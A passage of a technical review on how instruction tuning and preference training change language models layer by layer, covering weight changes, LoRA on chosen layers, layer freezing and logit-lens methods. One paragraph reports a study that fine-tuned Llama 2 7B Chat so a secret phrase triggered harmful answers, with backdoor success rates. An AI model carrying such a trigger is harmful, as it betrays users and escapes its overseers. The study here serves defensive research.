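The other exception, Gemma 2 2B, gives conflicting results. Its relative change peaks in the middle, at 0.057 to 0.064 in layers 5 to 14 (counting from 0), and falls to 0.022 near the output. But measured by cosine similarity between old and new weights, the change grows almost steadily with depth. The two measures shouldn't disagree this much. A matrix that moves by 2.2% of its norm must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.9997 with its old version, yet the average for layers 12 to 25 was 0.9989. Averaging over unequal matrices could explain only part of that gap. Wang's summary also gives the smallest change in any Gemma layer as 0.04, not 0.022. Until someone recalculates the Gemma profile, it is poor evidence for either a middle or a late peak.

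These weight changes may combine the effects of several stages of post-training. Wang suggests that the Llama 3.2 models changed so much because Meta used more reinforcement learning from human feedback. The OLMo 2 checkpoints, which separate the stages, are evidence against this explanation. Altaf found that in the 1B model, supervised instruction tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, DPO by 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%. For this model, at least, the difference between the base and final weights comes almost entirely from instruction tuning.

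This comparison requires the right base checkpoint. The weights of the instruction-tuned OLMo checkpoint have a cosine of 0.00 with those of the base model's main release, so they cannot descend from it. Altaf found the likely parent, with a cosine of 0.995, among the checkpoints from a later phase of pretraining. Rounding can also distort the results. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a format with about eight significant bits, and an update smaller than half the last bit disappears. In Altaf's first training runs, which kept the weights in this format throughout, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. In the released OLMo models, 39% of the weights are identical before and after DPO, but much of this may be due to rounding rather than to DPO targeting particular weights.

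### Attention, MLP and the output matrix

Post-training also changes some components within a layer more than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, plotted the relative change in each type of matrix, layer by layer, between a base Llama model and its tuned version. The MLP matrices, especially the gating matrices, changed more than the attention matrices. In a Llama MLP, one matrix computes a value for every neuron, the gating matrix determines how much of that value passes through, and a third matrix writes the result into the residual stream. Changing the gating matrix can therefore make an existing neuron active on inputs where it was previously inactive.

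This suggests that tuning may change when the model uses its features more than which features it has. But the size of a change can't establish that, and Sun and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal test. The pattern also may not hold in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, the matrix whose direction changed most was an attention matrix in the second-to-last layer.

The figures above leave out the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token, because it lies outside the layers. If tuning mainly taught a model to prefer different words, this matrix would be an obvious place for the change. Many smaller models, however, also use it to look up the vector of each input token. Changing it then alters both the first and last steps of the computation, so it makes little sense to call the change "late". Altaf reports that post-training changed this shared matrix by 13%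 in Qwen3 0.6B, about as much as the attention and MLP matrices (12.7%).

There is indirect evidence that such changes can matter. When Wang reset all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to their base weights at once, the loss on Wikipedia text rose from 3.22 to 5.91 nats, although a complete base model should predict plain text at least as well as its tuned version. If the output matrix and the normalisation step before it kept their tuned values, as Wang's description of the method suggests, the loss probably rose because they no longer fit the base version of the last layer. The same reset caused no rise in loss in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or two Qwen2.5 models, so changes at the output end of the network seem to matter only in some releases.

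### The gradient explanation

The usual explanation for late change is that the training signal enters at the output. Backpropagation works down from the last layer, calculating how a small change in each layer's output would affect the loss. In a network with $L$ layers, the signal at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{l}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{L}} \, (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{l+1})$$

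where $J_k$ describes how the vector that layer $k$ adds to the stream responds to a change in its input. In a 32-layer model, the signal passes through 27 of these factors before it reaches layer 5. If the factors tend to shrink it, early layers receive small gradients and move less.

But the formula doesn't require the signal to shrink. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual stream and carries the signal through unchanged, and $J_k$ can enlarge it. The explanation is weakened further because most developers train with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A layer whose gradients are ten times smaller may then take steps of almost the same length. How far its weights move depends more on whether its gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

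Wang looked for the predicted pattern in Gemma 2 2B by calculating each layer's gradient in the base model, relative to the layer's weights, on 12 short texts. The gradients were largest in layers 12 to 17 and shrank towards the output. They had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how far post-training had turned each layer's weights. However, the texts were general samples of facts, code, stories and questions. Google has not published the data it used to tune Gemma, and gradients on that data may have been distributed differently across the layers.

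### Giving every layer the same step size

Billa also tested the gradient explanation by intervening in training. In almost all of Billa's ordinary training runs, activations changed more in layers nearer the output. The standard learning rates favoured this pattern, because each layer's rate was 5% lower than that of the layer above, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model learned at about 57% of the top layer's rate. But the pattern also appeared in runs with the same learning rate for every layer, so the difference in rates can't be the main cause.

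To measure the rise, Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths. The distance is the difference left after centring both sets of activations, scaling them to the same size and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line through the seven distances. A slope of 0.2 means the distance increases by about 0.2 over the full depth of the model.

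The control, called equal-step, changes what happens after every step of the optimiser. If $\Delta W_\ell$ is the update that the optimiser has calculated for layer $\ell$, the layer instead moves by

$$0.001 \, \lVert W_\ell \rVert \, \frac{\Delta W_\ell}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}$$

Every layer keeps the direction of its update but moves by exactly 0.1% of its own norm. If large late updates were the whole reason for the rise, the slope should disappear. The table gives the results for causal language modelling, or predicting the next token of ordinary text, which is the closest of Billa's objectives to instruction tuning:

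| Model | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen 350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope grew in two of the small models, shrank in the third and vanished in the fourth. Billa links these differences to layer structure. In OPT and GPT-2, the MLP receives the output of the attention heads, while in CodeGen and Pythia the MLP and attention heads process the same input in parallel. The results for the larger models do not support such a simple rule, because at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters the order reversed and Pythia had the larger slope. Billa says the distinction narrows with scale, but with only one larger model of each type, it is unclear whether layer structure was ever the cause.

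The slope can also become steeper while the change becomes much less concentrated at the output, as happened in OPT 125M. Ordinary training moved its activations by 0.007 near the input and 0.278 at the output, a ratio of about 40. With equal steps, the figures were 0.092 and 0.378, a ratio of about 4. The slope rose because everything moved more. The same happened in GPT-2, where the ratio fell from about 10 to 4. Larger updates to the later layers therefore seem to account for much of the concentration, even in the two models where the slope increased.

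Pythia 160M's slope of zero is misleading in a different way. With equal steps, its activations changed by 0.373 near the input, 0.956 at 40% of the depth and 0.479 at the output. The change peaked in the middle, and a straight line fitted to values that rise and then fall can have a slope of zero.

The slope that remains after the control could come from changes accumulating across layers rather than from a special property of late layers. If each of 12 layers added an unrelated change of the same size, the difference between the old and new activations would be about 3.5 times as large after the last layer as after the first ($\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$). Billa interprets a remaining slope as a sign of structure in the model's representations, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a layer's own new weights from that of its changed input.

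The control also doesn't ensure that all layers end up equally far from where they started, because it fixes only the length of each step. Over a run's 15,625 steps, a layer would end up more than 15 times its original norm away if every step pointed the same way, but only about an eighth of its norm away if the steps were unrelated. A layer that receives a consistent training signal can therefore change far more than one that receives mostly noise.

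The training objective also makes a large difference. When Billa trained models to match two views of the same sentence, a task unlike pretraining, equal steps removed or reversed the rise in all four small text generators. In OPT 125M, for example, the slope went from 0.332 to −0.233. In ordinary training, the rise tended to be steeper for objectives that differed more from pretraining, as judged by their gradients at the last layer. Billa did not test instruction tuning, but it keeps the next-token loss used in pretraining, so its rise might be relatively gentle. All of the runs used text from Wikipedia, the equal-step runs stopped at 1.4 billion parameters, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. The results give good reason to doubt that late change has one universal cause, but Billa does not estimate how much of the late change in a chat model comes from the size of the updates.

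### What a small weight change can and cannot show

Post-training changes most of these models by less than a sixth of their weights' norm, and it is tempting to conclude that it is superficial. Some researchers have made a more refined version of this argument using rank. A weight matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value $\sigma_i$, and the rank is the number of directions whose strength isn't zero. In trained matrices that is nearly all of them, so researchers often use the effective rank, which gives weak directions less weight:

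$$\mathrm{eRank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A matrix with 100 equally strong directions has an effective rank of 100. If one direction had nearly all the strength, the effective rank would be close to 1.

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, in *Timber* (2025), found that post-training hardly changed the effective rank of the weights in Llama and Qwen3 models, and they took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3 0.6B and found the same thing, a change of only 0.13%. Altaf then asked what a meaningless change of the same size would do. For each attention and MLP matrix in the base model, Altaf generated random numbers, scaled them to the norm of the real update and added them to the weights. A second version kept the singular values of the real update but pointed them in random directions.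 The models then had to solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions:

| Version of Qwen3 0.6B | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random update (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Tuned model | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Tuned model plus random update | 11.9% | – |

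The effective rank stayed within half a percent of its original value both after the real update, which produced a working assistant, and after random updates of exactly the same size, which destroyed most of the model's ability to do arithmetic. Neither effective rank nor size distinguishes these updates, which differed in direction. An update of this size leaves the effective rank almost unchanged, so the small change isn't evidence that post-training is superficial or, as Altaf points out, that it is deep.

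Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran too long. The randomly altered base models hit the length limit on 29 to 59% of answers, compared with 5% for the intact base model. But the answers they did finish were right only 7 to 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the intact base model, so the length limit doesn't explain all of the loss. The five-point difference between the base and tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base model answered after eight worked examples and the tuned model answered in its chat template. The test covers one small model and one task, which is enough to provide a counterexample to the argument from rank but not to estimate how fragile models are in general.

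The size of an update may still be informative when comparing real updates with each other. Across Wang's eight pairs, models whose weights changed more tended to gain more on the MMLU exam questions (a correlation of 0.82). Gemma 2 2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points, while Mistral and the two larger Qwen2.5 models barely gained or got slightly worse. But eight models from four companies differ in many other ways, and a test of knowledge wouldn't measure most of what instruction tuning is for. Within one model, a larger update isn't necessarily better. When Altaf shrank the whole post-training update of Qwen3 0.6B to about three quarters of its size, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.8% on GSM8K but may have fallen on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

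Since even a random matrix gives misleading comparisons on some measures, Altaf also trained models on different kinds of text to see whether instruction tuning leaves a recognisable mark. Qwen2.5 0.5B received roughly equal amounts of instruction data, Wikipedia articles, Python code or Wikipedia text with the words of each article in random order. The measure was stable rank, the squared norm of the update divided by the square of its largest singular value. As a share of the maximum, it was 0.436 for a random matrix, so the lower values for real updates mean that a few strong directions dominate them:

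| Training text | Stable rank of the update |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 0.042 |

Every kind of training text, including instruction data, produced a concentrated update, and scrambled text produced the most concentrated one. A concentrated update therefore isn't evidence that training made a small, targeted adjustment to style. Instruction tuning also didn't stand out in how concentration varied with depth. The stable rank of its update was between 0.091 and 0.103 in every quarter of the network, and the updates from Wikipedia and code had similar profiles.

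The comparison for DPO is even starker. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that there was no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two weight updates were the same size and had almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055). Their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two DPO runs with correct labels. Preference learning was weak in this experiment, and stronger training might leave a clearer trace, but here the weight measurements gave almost no indication of whether the model had learned anything about which answers people prefer. Partly for this reason, other researchers have tried to define superficiality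 without reference to weights, for example by the length of the program needed to get a given performance out of a base model.

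## Training only some of the layers

The size of a change in activations or weights doesn't show whether the change matters for behaviour. Training only some of the layers tests this more directly. If instruction tuning works mainly through the late layers, training only those layers should give nearly the same result as training all of them, and freezing them should make the result clearly worse. Recent experiments mostly go against both predictions, although many of the measured differences are small and few of the tests measure instruction-following on its own.

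### How LoRA restricts training

Most of these experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \beta B A$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 64, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves as before.

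A LoRA update can have at most $r$ independent directions, but this limit often lowers performance only slightly. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model's length-corrected win rate against reference answers, as scored by a judge, was 25.2% when they trained all the weights, 25.0% with LoRA at rank 128 and 22.0% at rank 8.

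Each matrix has its own $A$ and $B$, so researchers can restrict training to certain depths by adding LoRA only to those layers.

### Training one fifth of the network

Zhao, Gong and colleagues used this method to compare the layers that change most with the layers where training helps most. They started with the released models. For OLMo 2 32B, which has 64 layers, they averaged the activations over each text and calculated CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of inputs. CKA between the base and tuned models was above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' mean activations was below 1 in most layers but rose to more than 12 within the last five. Some of that rise may be due to activations growing much larger near the output in both models.

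Weight changes also grew towards the output. In OLMo 2 13B, they rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one. This makes the late layers look like the natural place for tuning to work.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues then divided each model into five equal segments and added LoRA to different combinations of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. They tested the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics questions:

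| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best selection reported | Poor selection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.19 | – | 0.135 (last fifth) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (second fifth) | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (second to fourth fifths) | 0.22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third fifths) | 0.25 (first fifth) |

Training only the last fifth of the 1B model's layers gave a worse result than training all of them. For the 7B model, training only one fifth of the layers worked much better than training them all. Zhao, Gong and colleagues call that fifth "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second from the input, which would be roughly layers 7 to 13 in a 32-layer model.

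Dividing the 13B model's layers more finely gave a similar result on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hateful statements. Training one tenth of the layers at a time gave an accuracy of 0.450 for the first tenth, 0.477 for the fifth and 0.382 for the last.

Their explanation is that new information overwrites old features in the late layers, whereas the middle layers can absorb it without losing what pretraining taught. To support this, they measured perplexity on the texts of two instruction benchmarks. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The untuned 13B model scored 14.53 on IFEval. Training the third and fourth fifths of the layers gave 14.54, the last fifth 14.65 and all layers 14.70. But these scores differ by only about 1%, and a model that had learned less would also stay closer to its original perplexity. The best GSM8K score came from training the second fifth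 as well, so the 14.54 isn't the perplexity of the most successful model.

### How strong the evidence is

The GSM8K results are less secure than the table suggests. All the scores in it are multiples of 0.005, as they would be with 200 test problems. If that was the number, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of a score $p$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}} \approx 0.03$$

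The difference between two independent scores would then have a standard error of about 0.046. The 7B model's improvement of 0.095 is about twice that, but the two larger models' improvements of 0.03 are smaller than one standard error. Testing both versions on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but picking the best of several selections after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain.

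The size of the main result is also unclear. The abstract gives a gain of up to 10.2% for OLMo 2 7B on GSM8K, but the rise from 0.28 to 0.375 is 9.5 percentage points, or 34% in relative terms.

Comparing LoRA in one fifth of the layers with LoRA in all of them also changes the rank, which must be about five times higher in the smaller set to keep the number of trainable parameters constant. The higher rank, or a learning rate that happened to suit it, could explain part of the gain. Comparing one fifth of the layers with another avoids this problem.

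GSM8K also measures mathematical ability. A model can follow the instruction to solve a problem and get the arithmetic wrong, and a base model can solve it from worked examples without instruction tuning. The 32B model's best score was lower than the 7B model's, which suggests that something besides mathematical ability, perhaps the answer format or the training settings, limited the scores. If the ToxiGen task was to sort a balanced set of statements into hateful and harmless, even the best score, 0.477, was slightly worse than random guessing.

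As a second test, Zhao, Gong and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the released base and tuned models. On MMLU, the exam questions, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo 2 13B lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The full MMLU test set has 14,042 questions. For an accuracy of 65%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.004$$

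so even the largest effect, about 42 questions, is smaller than one standard error. Both versions answered the same questions, which helps, but not by enough to rescue the result. If the exchange had changed whether 5% of the answers were right, the standard error of the difference would still be about 0.002. With a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single score would be 0.015. Zhao, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small and rely on the trend appearing across datasets and models. MMLU is also a poor choice for this purpose, since it mostly tests knowledge that the base model already has.

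For their weight measurements, they fine-tuned the models on a separate downstream dataset and recorded the changes, rather than subtracting the released base weights from the released tuned weights. They counted only the attention matrices, although the MLP matrices changed more in Sun and colleagues' Llama comparison. Their finding that weight changes grew towards the output therefore doesn't contradict the nearly flat profiles that Wang found in most released models, and it can't show how much the released OLMo 2 models changed at each depth.

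There is still a reasonable case for doubting that training only the late layers is enough to teach a model to solve mathematics problems. The evidence that the middle layers are the best ones to train for instruction-following is much weaker.

### Preference training in the first layers

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows a larger effect of depth and measures conversation more directly. They first tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues, then applied DPO. In separate runs, they allowed only the first or last one or three layers to change during DPO. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers, here corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench scores conversations of two turns:

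| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dialogue tuning only) | 3.1% | 3.6% | 6.71 |
| Last layer | 4.0% | 8.2% | 5.67 |
| Last three layers | 4.1% | 10.4% | 6.32 |
| First layer | 14.9% | 24.8% | 7.37 |
| First three layers | 16.4% | 25.3% | 7.40 |
| All layers | 20.2% | 26.2% | 7.47 |

(The MT-Bench scores in the first and last rows are averages of separate scores for the two turns.)

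On Arena-Hard, training only the first layer achieved 94% of the improvement from training every layer. Training only the last three achieved 30%, and it lowered the MT-Bench score below its starting point.

One possible reason is that a change in the first layer affects the input of all 31 layers above it, so those layers can turn a small signal into many changes in the answer. The last layer can only use what is already in the residual stream, and no further layers can build on what it adds. This would give early layers an advantage, but it doesn't mean they are always the best ones to train. In the experiments on OLMo 2, training only the first fifth of the layers worked poorly.

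Zhu and colleagues didn't test the middle layers, so their results don't show which layers are best to train. They also used one learning rate for all four restricted runs, which may have suited the first layers better than the last. The learning rate can matter a great deal. When they raised it tenfold for full training of Qwen2.5 7B, the Arena-Hard score fell from 45.5% to 31.0%. The model had also learned to answer instructions before DPO began, so training the early layers may work well for shifting an assistant towards preferred answers without working equally well for turning a base model into an assistant.

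### Freezing the matrices that matter least

Supervised instruction tuning is closer to the question. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) experimented with it on models including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, and Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each have 225 of these.

Their method learns how much each matrix's update contributes. They first train LoRA until the loss is stable. Then they freeze everything and multiply each update by a number between 0 and 1:

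$$W_i = W_{0,i} + \beta \, \sigma(s_i) \, B_i A_i$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any score $s_i$ into a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the scores, raising or lowering each one depending on whether more or less of the update reduces the loss. The scores then give a ranking of the matrices.

Shi and colleagues compared the top 75% of matrices after training on three instruction datasets. Their measure of overlap was the Jaccard similarity, the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was between 0.89 and 0.93. This sounds higher than it is, because two random sets of that size would already overlap a lot:

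$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 + 0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.75} = 0.6$$

Still, 0.9 is far above 0.6 and about as high as the overlap between runs on the same dataset with different random seeds (0.91 to 0.92), so the choice of dataset made almost no difference. The overlap between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B was only 0.70.

Shi and colleagues take the agreement between datasets as a sign that alignment teaches similar capabilities whatever the data. They connect this to the finding that tuning mostly changes stylistic words. But the ranking could also reflect the base model, because if some matrices are easier to use for any new purpose, they will rank highly whether the data teaches style or something deeper. Two datasets of reasoning problems also gave overlapping sets, with a similarity of nearly 0.86 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so agreement between datasets isn't specific to conversational style.

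To check whether the ranking was useful, they froze the lowest-ranked matrices of Llama 2 7B, about a quarter of them, and compared this with freezing matrices at either end of the network or at random. GPT-4o graded the answers to two sets of prompts:

| Frozen during tuning | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| First matrices | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Last matrices | 5.65 | 3.99 |
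| Random (two draws) | 5.72, 5.62 | 3.96, 3.89 |
| Lowest-ranked matrices | 5.90 | 4.15 |

Freezing the last matrices didn't lower the MT-Bench score, and it lowered the Vicuna score no more than freezing randomly chosen matrices could. Freezing the first matrices did more harm. If tuning had to work through the final part of the network, freezing the last matrices should have done the most harm.

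These differences are close to the size of the noise, however. In another of the paper's tables, the same model with its lowest-ranked matrices frozen scores 4.33 on MT-Bench instead of 4.15, though the setup appears identical. The 0.27 difference between freezing the first matrices and freezing none is only moderately larger than this 0.18 discrepancy. The experiment counts against a strict version of the late-layer claim but doesn't establish that the first layers are especially important.

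Shi and colleagues also trained only the matrices of Mistral 7B that they ranked as most important. The model scored 4.39 on MT-Bench with the top 10% trained, 4.75 with the top 30%, and 4.68 with all of them. A minority of the matrices is apparently enough for this kind of tuning. Because they chose the matrices by importance, the result doesn't show that any particular depth matters more.

### Predicting the critical layers before training

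If the important layers hardly depend on the data, it might be possible to find them before training starts. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, looked for places where a model's activations change sharply from one layer to the next. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged its CKA with the $k$ layers on either side:

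$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k} \sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j \neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}\big(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\big)$$

A low value means the layer differs sharply from its neighbours. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the low values were between layers 8 and 14, and little changed after layer 15.

They then fine-tuned the model and put the old weights back into one small group of neighbouring layers at a time. If the loss rose a lot, they called the layer at the centre of the group critical. Layers with low $\delta_\ell$ tended to be critical. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

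This is better evidence about what training uses than a run that trains only some layers, because all the layers could change and the test came afterwards. But Llama 2 7B Chat had already been instruction-tuned. For the base version, which is the kind of model instruction tuning starts from, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, so the method had little or no predictive value. The results therefore apply more to adapting an existing assistant than to creating one.

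Liu and colleagues also trained only the five layers with the lowest $\delta_\ell$. Over the first 50 steps on Dolly, an instruction dataset, the loss fell almost as fast as when they trained the whole model, and faster than when they trained only the five layers with the highest $\delta_\ell$. Most of the layers with the highest $\delta_\ell$ were probably late ones, since little changed after layer 15.

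Freezing layers gave a matching result when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which a secret phrase led to harmful answers. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after ordinary training, 17.7% with the five least critical layers frozen, and 9.0% with the five most critical frozen. So the critical layers mattered more, but the model could still learn some of the behaviour without changing them.

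Liu and colleagues removed the strongest direction of variation from the activations at layer 12 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The meaning of 87% of the answers stayed the same, and the most common change was to template phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response". Removing this direction at layer 6 or 20 didn't affect the final answers. Even the format of an answer can therefore depend on information in the middle of the network, though the last layers seem the obvious place for it to be determined.

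### Removing layers from a trained model

Training only some of the layers shows where a model can learn. In another common test, researchers remove a layer from a trained model by leaving out what that layer adds to the residual stream, then measure how much performance drops.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) tests the effect of removing layers from base models and from versions with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation. Removing a few critical layers lowered accuracy on mathematical reasoning by as much as 80%, but affected factual recall less. The same layers remained critical after every kind of post-training, which suggests that they acquired their role during pretraining.

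This suggests another explanation for the GSM8K results. If a base model uses its middle layers for mathematics, LoRA might improve mathematics most when it adjusts those layers. The middle layers would then have an advantage because the test is mathematical, and a test of tone or answer format might favour different layers. Confirming this would require both studies to examine the same models.

Removing one layer at a time has a weakness of its own. If two layers do the same job, removing either one does little harm and both look unimportant. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. With $L$ layers, where $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the layers in $S$ active, the value of layer $\ell$ is

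$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{S \not\ni \ell} \frac{|S|!\,(L - |S| - 1)!}{L!} \big[ v(S \cup \{\ell\}) - v(S) \big]$$

This is the layer's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the layers. A 32-layer model has more than two billion sets $S$ for each layer, so they estimated the values from a sample.

A layer's importance can be estimated with less compute by comparing its input and output and treating the layer as unimportant if their cosine similarity is high. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity poorly predicts how much performance a model loses without the layer.

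Removal tests also share a limit with the patching experiment by Li and colleagues, because a layer may be essential as a result of pretraining rather than tuning.

### Why one sufficient set of layers proves little

Restricted training has a corresponding limit. If training a set of layers alone is enough, it doesn't follow that ordinary training relies on that set. Take a model with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight, so that the output is

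$$y = w_2 w_1 x$$

Suppose a model has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. Both weights start at 1, and tuning should double the output. Training either weight alone works, because it can grow to 2. But if both can change, gradient descent raises them equally, to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Ordinary training therefore changes both layers, even though changing either one would be enough. Putting either weight back to 1 afterwards reduces the output from $2x$ to $1.41x$.

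Zhu and colleagues inserted a copy of the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B before the original layers. They set up the copy so that it initially passed its input through unchanged, then trained only that layer with DPO. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.5%, compared with 20.2% when they trained the original model in full. Training the new layer was enough to match full training on this benchmark, but ordinary training can't have relied on that layer, because the original model doesn't contain it.

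A failure is more informative, provided that the learning rate and other settings were suitable. If training only the last three layers gives much less of the improvement than training every layer, changes to those layers alone probably aren't enough. The late changes in an ordinary tuned model could still be important in combination with earlier ones, as the second weight is in the two-layer example. To find out, researchers need to take a model that has already gone through ordinary tuning, replace its late layers with the base model's, and see which parts of the new behaviour disappear.

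## When predictions settle, and what exchanging late layers does

Several studies have exchanged layers between base and tuned models. The late layers matter, at least for the style of an answer, but much of their effect depends on changes that tuning made to earlier layers. Some of the evidence concerns how early in the network a model arrives at its next-token prediction. To measure that, researchers need to read predictions before the last layer.

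### Reading a prediction early

A model normally applies its output step, a normalisation and the output matrix, only after the last layer. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can also apply that step to the vector after, say, layer 12. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). (Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) The prediction after layer $l$ is

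$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these intermediate predictions approached the final one gradually and often came close to it well before the end. Not every token followed this pattern. When the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, that word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

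The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of two other models, the lens often just returned the input token. A nonsensical prediction may therefore mean only that a layer stores information in different coordinates from the final layer.

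Their tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that convert the layer's output into the form the output step expects:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, leaving the model's own weights fixed, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The "tuned" in "tuned lens" refers to this training, not to instruction tuning, and the lens works on base models too. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on the base model LLaMA 13B and applied it to the model's tuned version, Vicuna 13B. On assistant conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

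The tuned lens can also mislead. Because it is trained to match the final prediction, it can learn to infer that prediction from information that the model itself uses only in later layers. Results are more convincing when both lenses agree.

### Measuring the distance to the final prediction

The usual measure of how far an intermediate prediction lies from the final one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to compare attention patterns. With $L$ layers, it is

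$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(l)} \,\|\, p^{(L)}\big) = \sum_v p^{(l)}(v) \ln \frac{p^{(l)}(v)}{p^{(L)}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible after the cheese instruction: "Fromage", which answers it, and "Translate", which continues the worksheet. If an intermediate layer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the final prediction is 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

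$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

It is zero only if the two predictions are identical. It also depends on their order. The same numbers give 0.23 if the final prediction comes first.

The result depends heavily on how confident the final prediction is. If the model ends at 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the same intermediate prediction is about 1.18 nats away, nearly four times as far. A tuned model could therefore seem to settle later just because it ends up more certain, even if its intermediate layers make the same predictions as the base model's.

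### Tuned models settle later

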